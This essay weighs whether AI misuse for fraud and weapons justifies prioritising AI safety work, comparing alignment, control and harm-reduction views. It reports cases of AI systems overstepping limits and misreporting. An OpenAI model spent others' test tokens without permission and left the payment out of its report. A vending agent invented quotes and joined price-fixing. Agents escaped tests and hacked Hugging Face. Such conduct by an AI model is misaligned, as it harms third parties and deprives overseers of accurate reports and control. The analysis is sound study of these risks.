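# Whether the misuse of AI for crime and weapons justifies prioritising AI safety work

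## The question and its terms

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a blackmailer fabricates a photograph. AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from AI. It includes research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, measures that stop AI systems from helping criminals, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rules for the companies that build the systems. Some people who fund or do this work think that the misuse of AI for crime and weapons is enough to make it a priority. Others would leave criminals to the police and focus on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, or would spend the money on a different problem, such as malaria.

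In the kind of scenario the first group has in mind, a gang uses AI to defraud thousands of people at once. It gets money from the frauds and secrets from the accounts it breaks into, and uses them to bribe or blackmail insiders at a site that stores nuclear material. The gang then obtains some of the material, or just claims to have it, and threatens to attack a city unless a government pays.

A chain of harm is a sequence like this one, in which each step depends on the one before it and the last is the harm people fear most. The question is how likely such chains are, and what that implies about where money and effort should go. The early steps matter by themselves, because a fraud victim has lost their savings whether or not the gang ever goes near a nuclear site. AI helps mostly with those early steps, since no language model can supply plutonium. Threatening to use a nuclear weapon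 is also much easier than obtaining one, because a bluff needs no plutonium.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

People commonly sort AI disasters by whose aims the bad outcome serves, a scheme that *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) sets out and then criticises. In misuse, the people involved wanted the outcome. In misalignment, the outcome serves an aim the AI system acts on, but the system's makers did not want it. In an accident, nobody in charge wanted the outcome, and it happened through error.

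A scam call in which the caller uses a synthetic voice to pass for a relative is a plain case of misuse, because the caller intends the outcome, an emptied account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety strategy of the AI developer Google DeepMind, lists such impersonation among the typical publicly known misuses of the time.

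*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a recent case of misalignment. In June 2026 someone asked an internal OpenAI research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on a test network. This required small fees in test tokens, but the prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens, and used them to pay the fees. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later. The damage was close to nothing, but nobody had asked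 for the theft, and OpenAI lists it among 19 incidents in its public record of misaligned behaviour.

Shah and colleagues call accidents "mistakes". They imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. They distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew, in a very broad sense of the word. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, and as a mistake if the cause lies in surroundings the system had no information about. By that standard the wallet case is clearly misalignment, because the missing permission appears in the model's own reasoning.

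Some cases fit two categories at once, such as when a user tells an agent to make money and the agent commits fraud unasked. The testing company Andon Labs has produced something close to this in simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how the company told AI models to run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and make more money than the others. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, set a record with a mean final balance of $11,182. It invented rival quotes when haggling with suppliers and joined price-fixing schemes after noting at one point that price-fixing could break American antitrust law. Across six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while a competing OpenAI model paid $655.

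Whether the invented quotes are a case of misalignment or misuse depends on what the agent's owner wanted. If the owner would be appalled to learn of them, the agent is misaligned. If the owner gave the order hoping for exactly this, and was glad not to have to spell it out, the owner has misused the agent, though it may also have acted against what its developer intended. The logs could look identical in both cases. Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command* gives a smaller, everyday example, in which an Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled someone else's place.

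Grace thinks such mixtures are the normal case. In her example, Bob buys an AI system that will make his business thrive, though he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. If they do, the outcome will serve the AI systems' strange aims, but Bob will also have chosen it knowingly, and the legislators who let him choose may have made a mistake. *Reframing AGI threat models* (Ngo, 2024) goes further and argues that the distinction between misuse and misalignment breaks down as AI systems become more agentic, because misusing a capable agent will mostly consist of telling it to act on its own. Ngo prefers to speak of misaligned coalitions, groups of people and AI systems that pursue power together by illegitimate means.

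These objections are right about the cases, and they matter for the chain above, in which the gang may well hand most of the fraud to agents. The categories are still useful for a more modest purpose, which is choosing safety measures. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and leave things out. They also have a fourth category, for harms that arise from the interaction of many actors with no single one at fault. They sort by who has the bad intent because different measures work against a person with bad intent and an AI with bad intent, and they recommend using both sets of measures for mixed cases.

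Definitions of misuse also differ on whether the user must act against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues require this. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, require only that someone intentionally use AI to achieve a harmful outcome, which excludes accidents and incompetence. The wider definition suits crime and weapons better, because a gang that trains or modifies its own model is its own developer, and the narrower definition would exclude its crimes. The wider definition leaves open what counts as harmful, and Anderljung and Hazell admit this is a political question, though hardly a contentious one for fraud or nuclear threats.

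### The kinds of safety work

"AI safety work" covers activities with quite different targets. The sorting below largely follows Shah and colleagues.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Better ways for people to judge a model's output, training that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) | Misalignment |
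| Safeguards | Training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and out, monitoring accounts, limiting access to vetted users | Misuse |
| Control | Treating the model as an untrusted employee: logging, restricted permissions, sealed-off test environments | Mainly misalignment |
| Security of model weights | Keeping thieves from copying the parameters that make up a model, after which they could strip out its safeguards | Mainly misuse |
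| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Finding out whether a model could do serious harm at all, in a criminal's hands or on its own account | Both |
| Rules for developers | Making every developer take such measures, so that criminals cannot simply switch to the laxest one | Both |

The wallet case shows how little one kind of safety work can do about a problem that calls for another. No user had asked for anything harmful, so a filter for harmful requests would have caught nothing. According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI afterwards kept models off the internet during similar tests and widened its monitoring of what they do, which is control work. Conversely, a model that faithfully does what its user wants will help a fraudster unless someone has also taught it to refuse.

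In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) turn this into a general claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence. They consider both misaligned AGI and the misuse of aligned AGI to be catastrophic risks. They argue that alignment methods could in principle avoid making misuse easier, but that many current methods, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They propose reducing that risk through robustness, control and especially good governance.

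So whether misuse justifies AI safety work has a different answer for each row of the table. Evidence that AI is increasing fraud is a reason to fund account monitoring but hardly a reason to fund interpretability. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, it could even be a reason for caution about some alignment research. Someone who cites scam losses and then asks for money for "AI safety" should say which kind of work it would fund.

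### Uplift

Suppose a gang steals $1 million a year using hired writers, web searches and old templates, then switches to AI and steals $1.2 million (the numbers are invented). The whole $1.2 million is harm done with AI, but AI caused only $200,000 of it, because the gang would have stolen the rest anyway. Uplift is the difference between what an offender achieves with AI and what they could achieve with other available means.

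The distinction is hard to apply because nobody observes what the gang would have made that year without AI. A single gang's results can also understate or overstate AI's overall effect. Cheap tools may draw in people who could not have run a fraud before, and everything they take counts as uplift. Banks and mail providers also use AI to screen out the same messages, so the net effect on victims may be smaller than the effect on offenders. A single developer's contribution also depends on which other models are available. If a rival's product would have served the gang equally well, the developer's own model added nothing, even though AI as a whole added $200,000.

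Uplift also varies from one link of a chain to the next. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an offender usually has to combine what AI provides with things it does not: a toxin design is harmless until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it, and propaganda is ineffective without accounts that look authentic. In the example chain, AI could give the gang a large uplift at the start by writing every message to every fraud victim, but only a tiny one at the end, where the gang still needs an insider with access to the storage site and a way past the guards.

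Shah and colleagues ask a similar question when they test whether a model meaningfully adds to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. In April 2025, they thought early evidence suggested that the models then in existence did not. Those models are now a year and a half old, and the judgement covered only severe harm, so it does not rule out that they helped with everyday fraud.

### Expected harm

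Fraud happens every day, while nuclear blackmail is very rare, if it happens at all, so comparing them requires a common measure. One such measure is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and its chance in a given year is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 1.5 in 10,000 with it. The expected harm is then $100 million a year without AI and $150 million with it. AI therefore adds $50 million a year, as much as it adds through 250 gangs like the one above.

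These numbers are also invented, and the result is proportional to a probability that nobody has measured. For a chain of steps, that probability is the product of conditional probabilities, each the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. These are also difficult to estimate.

Equal expected harms may also not deserve equal treatment. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, and calls this a good approximation. Shah and colleagues treat severe harm as a separate category, arguing that we cannot wait to see it happen before deciding how to respond.

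### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A large expected harm does not yet make a problem the best place for the next dollar. There may be nothing useful to buy, or others may have bought it already. The usual tool for taking this into account is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at what later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In that form it is a product:

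good done per added unit of resources = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase per added unit)

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because it splits one estimate that is too hard to make directly into three that people can at least debate.

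Suppose that AI adds $10 billion a year to losses from fraud, and that the world spends $50 million a year on preventing this. Each percentage point of the problem solved is then worth $100 million. Suppose also that experts guess that doubling the spending would solve 5% of the problem, or 0.05 percentage points for every 1% of extra money. A further $1 million is a 2% increase, so it prevents $10 million of losses ($100 million × 0.05 × 2). If current spending were $5 billion and everything else stayed the same, the extra $1 million would be an increase of only 0.02% and would prevent $100,000 of losses. The return on each extra dollar would fall from $10 to 10 cents solely because others were already spending more on the problem.

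The formula gives the same answer if the 5% is an expected value, such as a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that halves the problem.

How pressing AI misuse looks depends heavily on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warn that a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to outscore a broad one, as malaria does against global health, so people can make a cause look more or less pressing by redefining it. They also insist that importance and neglectedness be scored for the same problem. Counting all fraud towards the importance of AI misuse, but only AI developers' safety teams towards the spending on it, would greatly exaggerate the case for the cause, because banks and police forces also spend money on fraud, most of it without AI in mind. 80,000 Hours usually leave such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and allow for it under tractability, since doubling the direct effort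 achieves less when others already do most of the effective work.

The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours give neglectedness too much weight with too little justification. 80,000 Hours partly concede this, saying that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. A shortage of people working on AI-assisted nuclear blackmail might mean that people have overlooked the problem, or that the guards at nuclear storage sites are already dealing with it.

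## The case that misuse makes AI safety a priority

The argument from misuse to AI safety work has five premises:

1. AI lowers the skill and money that serious crimes and weapons require.
2. Some people would use it for those purposes.
3. Some of the resulting harms would be vast or irreversible.
4. Existing defences will adapt too slowly to prevent them.
5. AI safety work reduces the harm by more than the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

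80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* mainly argues that AI will replace human labour and transform society within decades. It adds that even without such a transformation, malicious people could use AI to design new bioweapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and it counts this among the dangers that could be reason enough to work on specific AI risks.

### What each premise has to show

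Lower barriers matter only if AI helps with whatever holds offenders back. A fraudster who already writes convincing messages but has no way to move the money gains little from AI that writes better ones. The case for prioritising safety work therefore needs more than evidence that criminals use AI or that a model does well on a science exam. Safety work also has to be able to remove the help AI gives offenders, which is difficult if they can get the same help from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without safeguards.

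Some people would clearly use AI to steal. It is less clear that anyone would use it for mass killing, because the few people with the skill for it may not want to do it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI could change this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes passages of his essay in which he says biology worries him most. He describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and thinks the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI.

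Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people would release a dangerous pathogen if they could, and that one in 100,000 of them has the skill. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If AI raises the share with enough skill to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to 10, even though no one's motives have changed. This calculation assumes that these people lack only skill. Someone disturbed enough to want a pandemic may also lack the patience, money or discretion to prepare one, even with excellent coaching from AI.

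The size of the harm matters because a rare event must be very damaging for its expected harm to match that of everyday problems. Irreversibility matters because banks can compensate customers and change their security checks after a wave of fraud, but a society that has lost much of its population has no comparable chance to recover and correct its mistakes.

The premise about defences requires them to stay weak, since a defence that is weak today may be adequate next year. To show how slowly institutions can move, 80,000 Hours point to the roughly 50 years between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris climate agreement. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. Both concerns are about governments and whole societies, but a bank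 that loses money to fraud every week has a much more direct reason to adapt than any government had over the climate.

Without a comparison with other uses of the same effort, the argument shows at most that someone should act on misuse, and that could be a bank, a police force or a company that sells synthetic DNA. To support the comparison, 80,000 Hours cite a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They themselves estimate that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AGI, whereas a single environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. They are also optimistic about progress, because people are choosing to build these systems and so have some influence over the outcome.

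However, the head counts cover AI risk in general, not misuse specifically. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and puts the number for many other AI risks in the tens.

### The crime version and the weapons version

The same five premises serve two quite different arguments, one about crime and one about weapons.

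| Premise | Crime version | Weapons version |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the barrier | Fraud and extortion become cheaper, more convincing and easier to repeat | People without specialist training get expert help, and experts get better tools |
| Some people would use it | Criminals want money | A few people, groups or states want to kill or threaten on a huge scale |
| The harm is great | Many limited losses add up | A single event could kill millions |
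| Defences are too slow | Banks and police lag for years | The first attack succeeds before anyone has learned from one |
| Safety work does more good | Safeguards prevent more losses per dollar than bank checks or policing | A small cut in a small probability is worth more than the alternatives |

People can check the argument based on crime, because victims report losses, banks keep records, and researchers can compare one year with the next. Its weakness is that there is a limit to how large the losses can get, and banks and police already have strong reasons to reduce them.

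The weapons version of the argument has almost no track record to check. A decade without a catastrophic attack is about 90% likely if the chance of one is 1% a year, and still about 60% likely if the chance is 5% a year. Such a decade would therefore be only weak evidence of which figure is right, even though the expected harm is five times as large at 5% as at 1%.

The claim that AI increases fraud and the claim that it could help someone cause a pandemic need separate evidence. If reliable statistics showed that AI had doubled losses from fraud, we would learn that it produces persuasive messages cheaply, that criminals use it to make money, and that banks were slow to respond. We would not learn whether AI can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or whether any amateur would try. Likewise, if a model outscores virologists on a virology test, we learn nothing about how much money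 pensioners are losing to scams. The motives also differ, since a fraudster needs victims alive to profit from them.

The gang that uses fraud to pay for bribes at a nuclear site does little to connect the two versions, because fraud statistics bear only on the early steps of that chain. If AI doubled the number of gangs rich enough to attempt a bribe, it might double the number of attempts, but there would still be very few. We would also still not know how often an attempt leads to weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium fit for a nuclear explosive).

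### How 80,000 Hours assess catastrophic misuse

80,000 Hours' June 2025 profile, *Catastrophic AI misuse*, is entirely about weapons. 80,000 Hours expects advanced AI to speed up science, perhaps fitting decades of research into a few years, and fears that new weapons will be developed faster than the means to control them.

Some people who make this case worry most about bioweapons, because pathogens spread by themselves, often before anyone notices. AI could help novices do work that used to require an expert, and help experts make pathogens more dangerous. They also cite a 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, in which 73% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The share was higher, at 86%, for false information such as deepfakes. As Grace and her colleagues acknowledge, the answers do not show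 whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely or especially bad, so neither figure is an estimate of risk.

80,000 Hours do not think even the most damaging cyberattack would come close to causing extinction. They take cyberattacks seriously mainly because they could lead to the use of other weapons, for example by setting off a nuclear launch or giving a group the information it needs for a bioweapon.

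80,000 Hours also worries about technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Physicists first theorised about nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. The organisation cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen risks of human origin cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. That estimate includes risks that don't involve AI and harms that nobody intends, so the share due to AI misuse could be much smaller.

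New weapons could cause harm through arms races between states or through terrorists, who might use them for leverage or out of ideology. 80,000 Hours put the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at 1 in 3. They also cite a report in which researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that a state's mere belief that its opponents have new nuclear capabilities can upset deterrence. They think terrorists and rogue states are less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. Such groups might still steal a model, use deceptive prompts to get past a model's safeguards, or use an open-weight model. Misuse by criminal gangs therefore belongs with the threat that 80,000 Hours consider less likely, and their case does not include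 fraud.

On whether the problem is solvable, they list measures such as:

- liability for developers, licences for the most advanced systems, and controls on chip exports
- international agreements with inspections, on the model of nuclear monitoring
- models that refuse to help with weapons, and access to dangerous capabilities for vetted users only
- screening of DNA orders, and monitoring for signs of weapons development

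They see a lot of room for new ideas but don't estimate how much risk any measure would remove or how many people are working on misuse. They acknowledge that some measures may have important downsides. They are also unsure whether AI will substantially raise the risk of war in the short term, since it could help prevent false alarms and verify agreements.

80,000 Hours rank misuse below loss of control over AI, concentration of power and pandemics. It is one of their "emerging priorities", which they describe in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) as issues that are more speculative for now but could become critical. This ranking understates their concern about AI-assisted bioweapons, because they list engineered pandemics separately as a core problem. The lower ranking applies largely to cyberattacks as a route to other weapons and to weapons that do not exist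 yet. They also concede that AI progress might stall or its risks might prove smaller than they think, in which case factory farming or global health might be better causes.

### An earlier survey of scenarios

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, covers similar ground. It probably dates from around 2023, judging by the events it treats as recent. It starts from a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the risk from AI among several scenarios. Going by the median answers, they assigned about 40% of the risk to war, misuse and "other", though their median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7. Martin wrote stories about how the scenarios in that 40% might happen and scored each story from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, with a severity of 10 meaning certain existential catastrophe.

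| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 Second War | The United States and China fight over Taiwan with AI-designed weapons | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Terrorists get cheap, AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |
| Cascading Collapse | A computer virus brings down heavily automated economies | 4 | 4 |
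| Misaligned Metrics | Society comes to depend on unreliable AI systems | 7 | 2 |

Martin ranked war as the biggest threat overall. Large wars have happened before and have shown how war causes mass destruction. It is also fairly easy to see how particular AI technologies could make war more likely, for example by weakening deterrence. Most of the other scenarios depend on guesses about how society will respond to AI.

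The scores do little to settle the order. Multiplying them would put the terrorists slightly ahead of both wars, and Martin says that the terrorist scenario may be comparable. But Martin also says plainly that the scores are intuitions, and a 5 for plausibility does not mean a 50% chance. Nor are the scores entirely consistent, since the terrorist scenario gets 8 for severity but is described in a later summary as unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

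Martin also uses "misuse" for almost any catastrophe that follows from human decisions. The Catalytic Conflict scenario begins with a malfunction and Misaligned Metrics with careless adoption, so neither is about someone using AI to cause harm on purpose. In the scenario closest to the chain from fraud to nuclear blackmail, terrorists overcome their shortage of skilled people by using AI to radicalise or blackmail experts. Martin thinks this scenario may be too pessimistic about defences, because governments would have far greater resources and could see the danger coming.

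### Why the case persuades, and whether that matters

Many people find misuse easier to believe in than misalignment. To fear a takeover by misaligned AI, they have to believe that an AI system could pursue aims nobody gave it and defeat the people trying to stop it. According to 80,000 Hours, catastrophic misuse mostly depends on AI becoming a useful tool for designing weapons. People have long used machines to kill each other, so even someone who thinks of AI as just another machine can accept that.

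*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, goes further, arguing that misuse deserves more investment than misalignment. Its author expects AI to improve step by step, so that people will be able to use it to do great deliberate harm before any system can escape control. The grant-maker Future Fund had estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it ends or drastically limits humanity's future. The author argues that this estimate applies only if humanity first survives misuse, and puts the true figure well below 5%.

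That would be right only if there were roughly a two-in-three chance that misuse destroys humanity first, halts AI research, or prompts defences that also solve misalignment. One commenter objected that misuse of weaker AI could keep humanity from facing the control problem only by being an existential catastrophe itself, which seemed unlikely to the commenter. Another pointed out that a model has to be under control before anyone can make it refuse bad orders.

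The case from misuse also rests on some assumptions about what AI systems will want. Martin notes that misuse is the main danger only if AI advances gradually and the systems are either aligned well enough or limited enough in autonomy for people to stay in charge. A dictator could not use an AI to conquer the world if it did not follow his instructions. Fraud requires much less, since a chatbot that writes a good letter is already useful to a fraudster.

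Some reply that all this makes the case easier to accept but not a stronger reason to act, because the value of acting also depends on how much damage is at stake and how much of it the work would prevent. Suppose a donor is 95% sure that misuse will do $10 billion of damage, and thinks a $1 million grant would prevent a thousandth of it. The expected benefit is $9.5 million. The donor sees only a 2% chance of a misalignment catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage, but thinks a grant of the same size would prevent one part in 100,000 of it. The expected benefit is $20 million, so the grant against misalignment does more good. If that grant would prevent only one part in a million, its expected benefit falls to $2 million and the grant against misuse does more good.

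The reply is correct about the logic. Wide acceptance can even count against prioritising a cause, by making it less neglected. 80,000 Hours says that if working on its top problems were common sense, they would get more attention and would have to move down the list. But an argument that is easy to accept helps when the work needs public support. A legislator who thinks rogue AI is science fiction may still vote to make developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and those tests are useful against misalignment too.

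## The cases for putting other work first

A person can believe that AI will help criminals and still think AI safety work is a poor way to stop them. Banks and DNA suppliers might stop them more effectively. The money might also do more good if spent on keeping AI systems under human control, or on a problem unrelated to AI.

### Defending the places where harm is done

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would leave the main defences against misuse to banks, software maintainers and laboratories. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy gradually, because firms need time to build products and reorganise around them. They acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers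 do not have to wait for these changes. For misuse, they think the important questions are whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks.

Their main argument is that a model usually cannot tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose a criminal searches social media for personal details, picks an employee to target, sends them a convincing email and uses the stolen password to break into their company. As they explained earlier in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

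Developers may eventually be able to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, but that would not stop a criminal who never asks for anything the rules forbid. Developers could give the model more context by letting it read a user's files and search history, but this would create new opportunities to steal personal data. The problem of permitted requests also arises in biology, where most of a terrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and in propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, so even a model that never lied could help a propagandist.

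They would therefore concentrate on the places where attackers have to act. Email providers can block malicious links, software maintainers can fix bugs, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. The same reasoning favours bank checks to prevent fraud and guards at nuclear storage sites to prevent nuclear blackmail.

Defenders can use AI as well. Google has added language models to its tools for finding bugs in open-source software. If developers trained models to refuse to look for bugs, defenders would lose a useful tool, while determined attackers would train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report bugs, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes, and nobody restricted access to computers.

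They are sceptical of nonproliferation, or attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least somewhat enforceable because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They also reject the argument that misuse justifies prioritising AI safety work. In their view, relabelling existing dangers as AI risks and giving priority to AI-specific measures would be "highly counterproductive".

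This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but a weaker one against other safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is far easier to catch misuse afterwards by monitoring accounts, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the attack that followed. They also want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* calls safeguards modestly effective for models that a company hosts, but notes that sophisticated users can switch to open ones.

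The email example is also dated, because in it the criminal's own software holds the plan and the model writes only one message. An AI agent that did the whole job, from choosing the target to using the password, would have information about most of the crime. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts so that no single agent had enough information to refuse.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Companies learned to deal with computer worms over years of attacks, but an engineered pandemic might allow no second attempt. Even in computer security, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) warns that defenders may fall behind, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer obstacles. It cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months.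 Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises *AI as Normal Technology* but asks what happens if it is wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he worries that dangerous abilities emerge unexpectedly even for developers, which would make it hard to prepare the right defence.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a middle position. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, defines these as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. The buffers may be short, since IAPS puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If a new system for screening DNA orders took three years to set up, a seven-month buffer would cover only about a fifth of that time.

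Amodei's warning about biology allows somewhat more time. In a passage quoted by Axios, he says attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become widely possible. But he expects the danger to add up, over a few years and across millions of people, to a serious risk of an attack that kills millions. A few years might be enough to build better defences if governments used the time well. Narayanan and Kapoor are not confident that they will. They call the American government's record on this underwhelming and expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition.

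That is a reason to use safeguards as a stopgap, even for someone who agrees with them about where the permanent defences belong. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly treat society's adaptation to AI as a complement to controls on models.

### Putting loss of control first

A bank that uses AI to look for fraud relies on the AI to follow its instructions. People who give priority to the risk of losing control of AI doubt that this will remain a safe assumption.

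In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, makes the case for putting work on loss of control first. They expect AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. If such a system escaped human control, the loss could be permanent, because a system able to take control from people could probably also keep it. By contrast, a city that suffers a terrorist attack still has a government that can hunt for the attackers and prevent the next attack.

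They also think that ordinary defences would fail against such a system. Computer security assumes that you know which programs are on your side, that your enemies have limited resources, and that the legal order will outlast any attack. None of these assumptions is safe when the enemy is an AI much cleverer than its opponents. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. The CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own staff are Russian spies. Alignment research is the equivalent of making sure that the staff are loyal.

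Preventing misuse does not solve the alignment problem. Stopping every criminal will not be enough if alignment turns out to be hard, although criminals may become the main danger if it turns out to be easy. Misuse could probably cause human extinction only with very powerful AI, and systems that powerful might be able to cause it without human direction.

A further argument is that fewer institutions work on loss of control than on misuse. Police forces, banks and nuclear regulators existed long before AI, and they pursue criminals regardless of the tools involved. No comparable institution has long experience of checking what an AI system is trying to do. But by 80,000 Hours' count, far more specialists work on alignment and control than on many other AI risks. Whether loss of control is more neglected than misuse therefore depends on whether the work of banks and police counts as work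 on misuse. There may be few such institutions defending against weapons that nobody has invented yet.

Events in the summer of 2026 made the danger easier to picture. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that intruders had stolen data and spent several days in its systems. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the intruders were AI agents. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes this and other cases in which models escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that the communication and selflessness among the agents were the scariest part, and that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up".

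Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that such systems would fail early tests. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, and its makers shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with an important decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were indeed still in testing, but they harmed another company. The incident is good evidence that agents can attack outsiders without anyone asking them to, but much weaker evidence that they could take control of a society and keep it.

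In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others agree that alignment is unsolved, that it deserves investment, and that it should not be the only defence against misaligned systems. They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They differ on when that will happen. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, and accept that if it arrives within a decade, their "normal technology" view will have failed or stopped being useful.

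This agreement supports the main argument against putting loss of control first, which is that misuse may do great harm sooner and may be easier to reduce. If AI remains a normal technology for several more years, most of the harm in those years will probably come from people using it. There are also known ways to make misuse harder, such as monitoring accounts and screening DNA orders, but nobody knows how to make a system much cleverer than its developers reliably do what they want.

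However, work on a later problem should sometimes start first. If alignment research needs ten years and strong AGI arrives in eight, the research is already late, while a bank can improve its fraud checks next year and soon see results. There is also little evidence on which kind of work achieves more. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, an older forum post, describes a search for research comparing the two that found none. The closest match was a survey in which experts disagreed widely, and it did not explain their reasons.

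### Spending the money outside AI

The most direct way to keep gangs from getting nuclear material is to guard it better. Suppose that ten gangs a year try to bribe an insider at a nuclear site, and that four of them can afford to only because of AI-assisted fraud (these numbers are invented, and surely far too high). Perfect safeguards on every AI model would prevent four attempts. A rule against entering the storage area alone would stop five if it defeated half of all attempts, and it would work equally well against gangs that made their money from drugs. But it would not help the victims of the fraud or protect against a gang that only claims to have the material.

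Preparing for pandemics has the same advantage, since it protects people from both natural and engineered viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor note the old complaint that governments massively underinvest in it, and would be glad if fear of AI made governments spend more.

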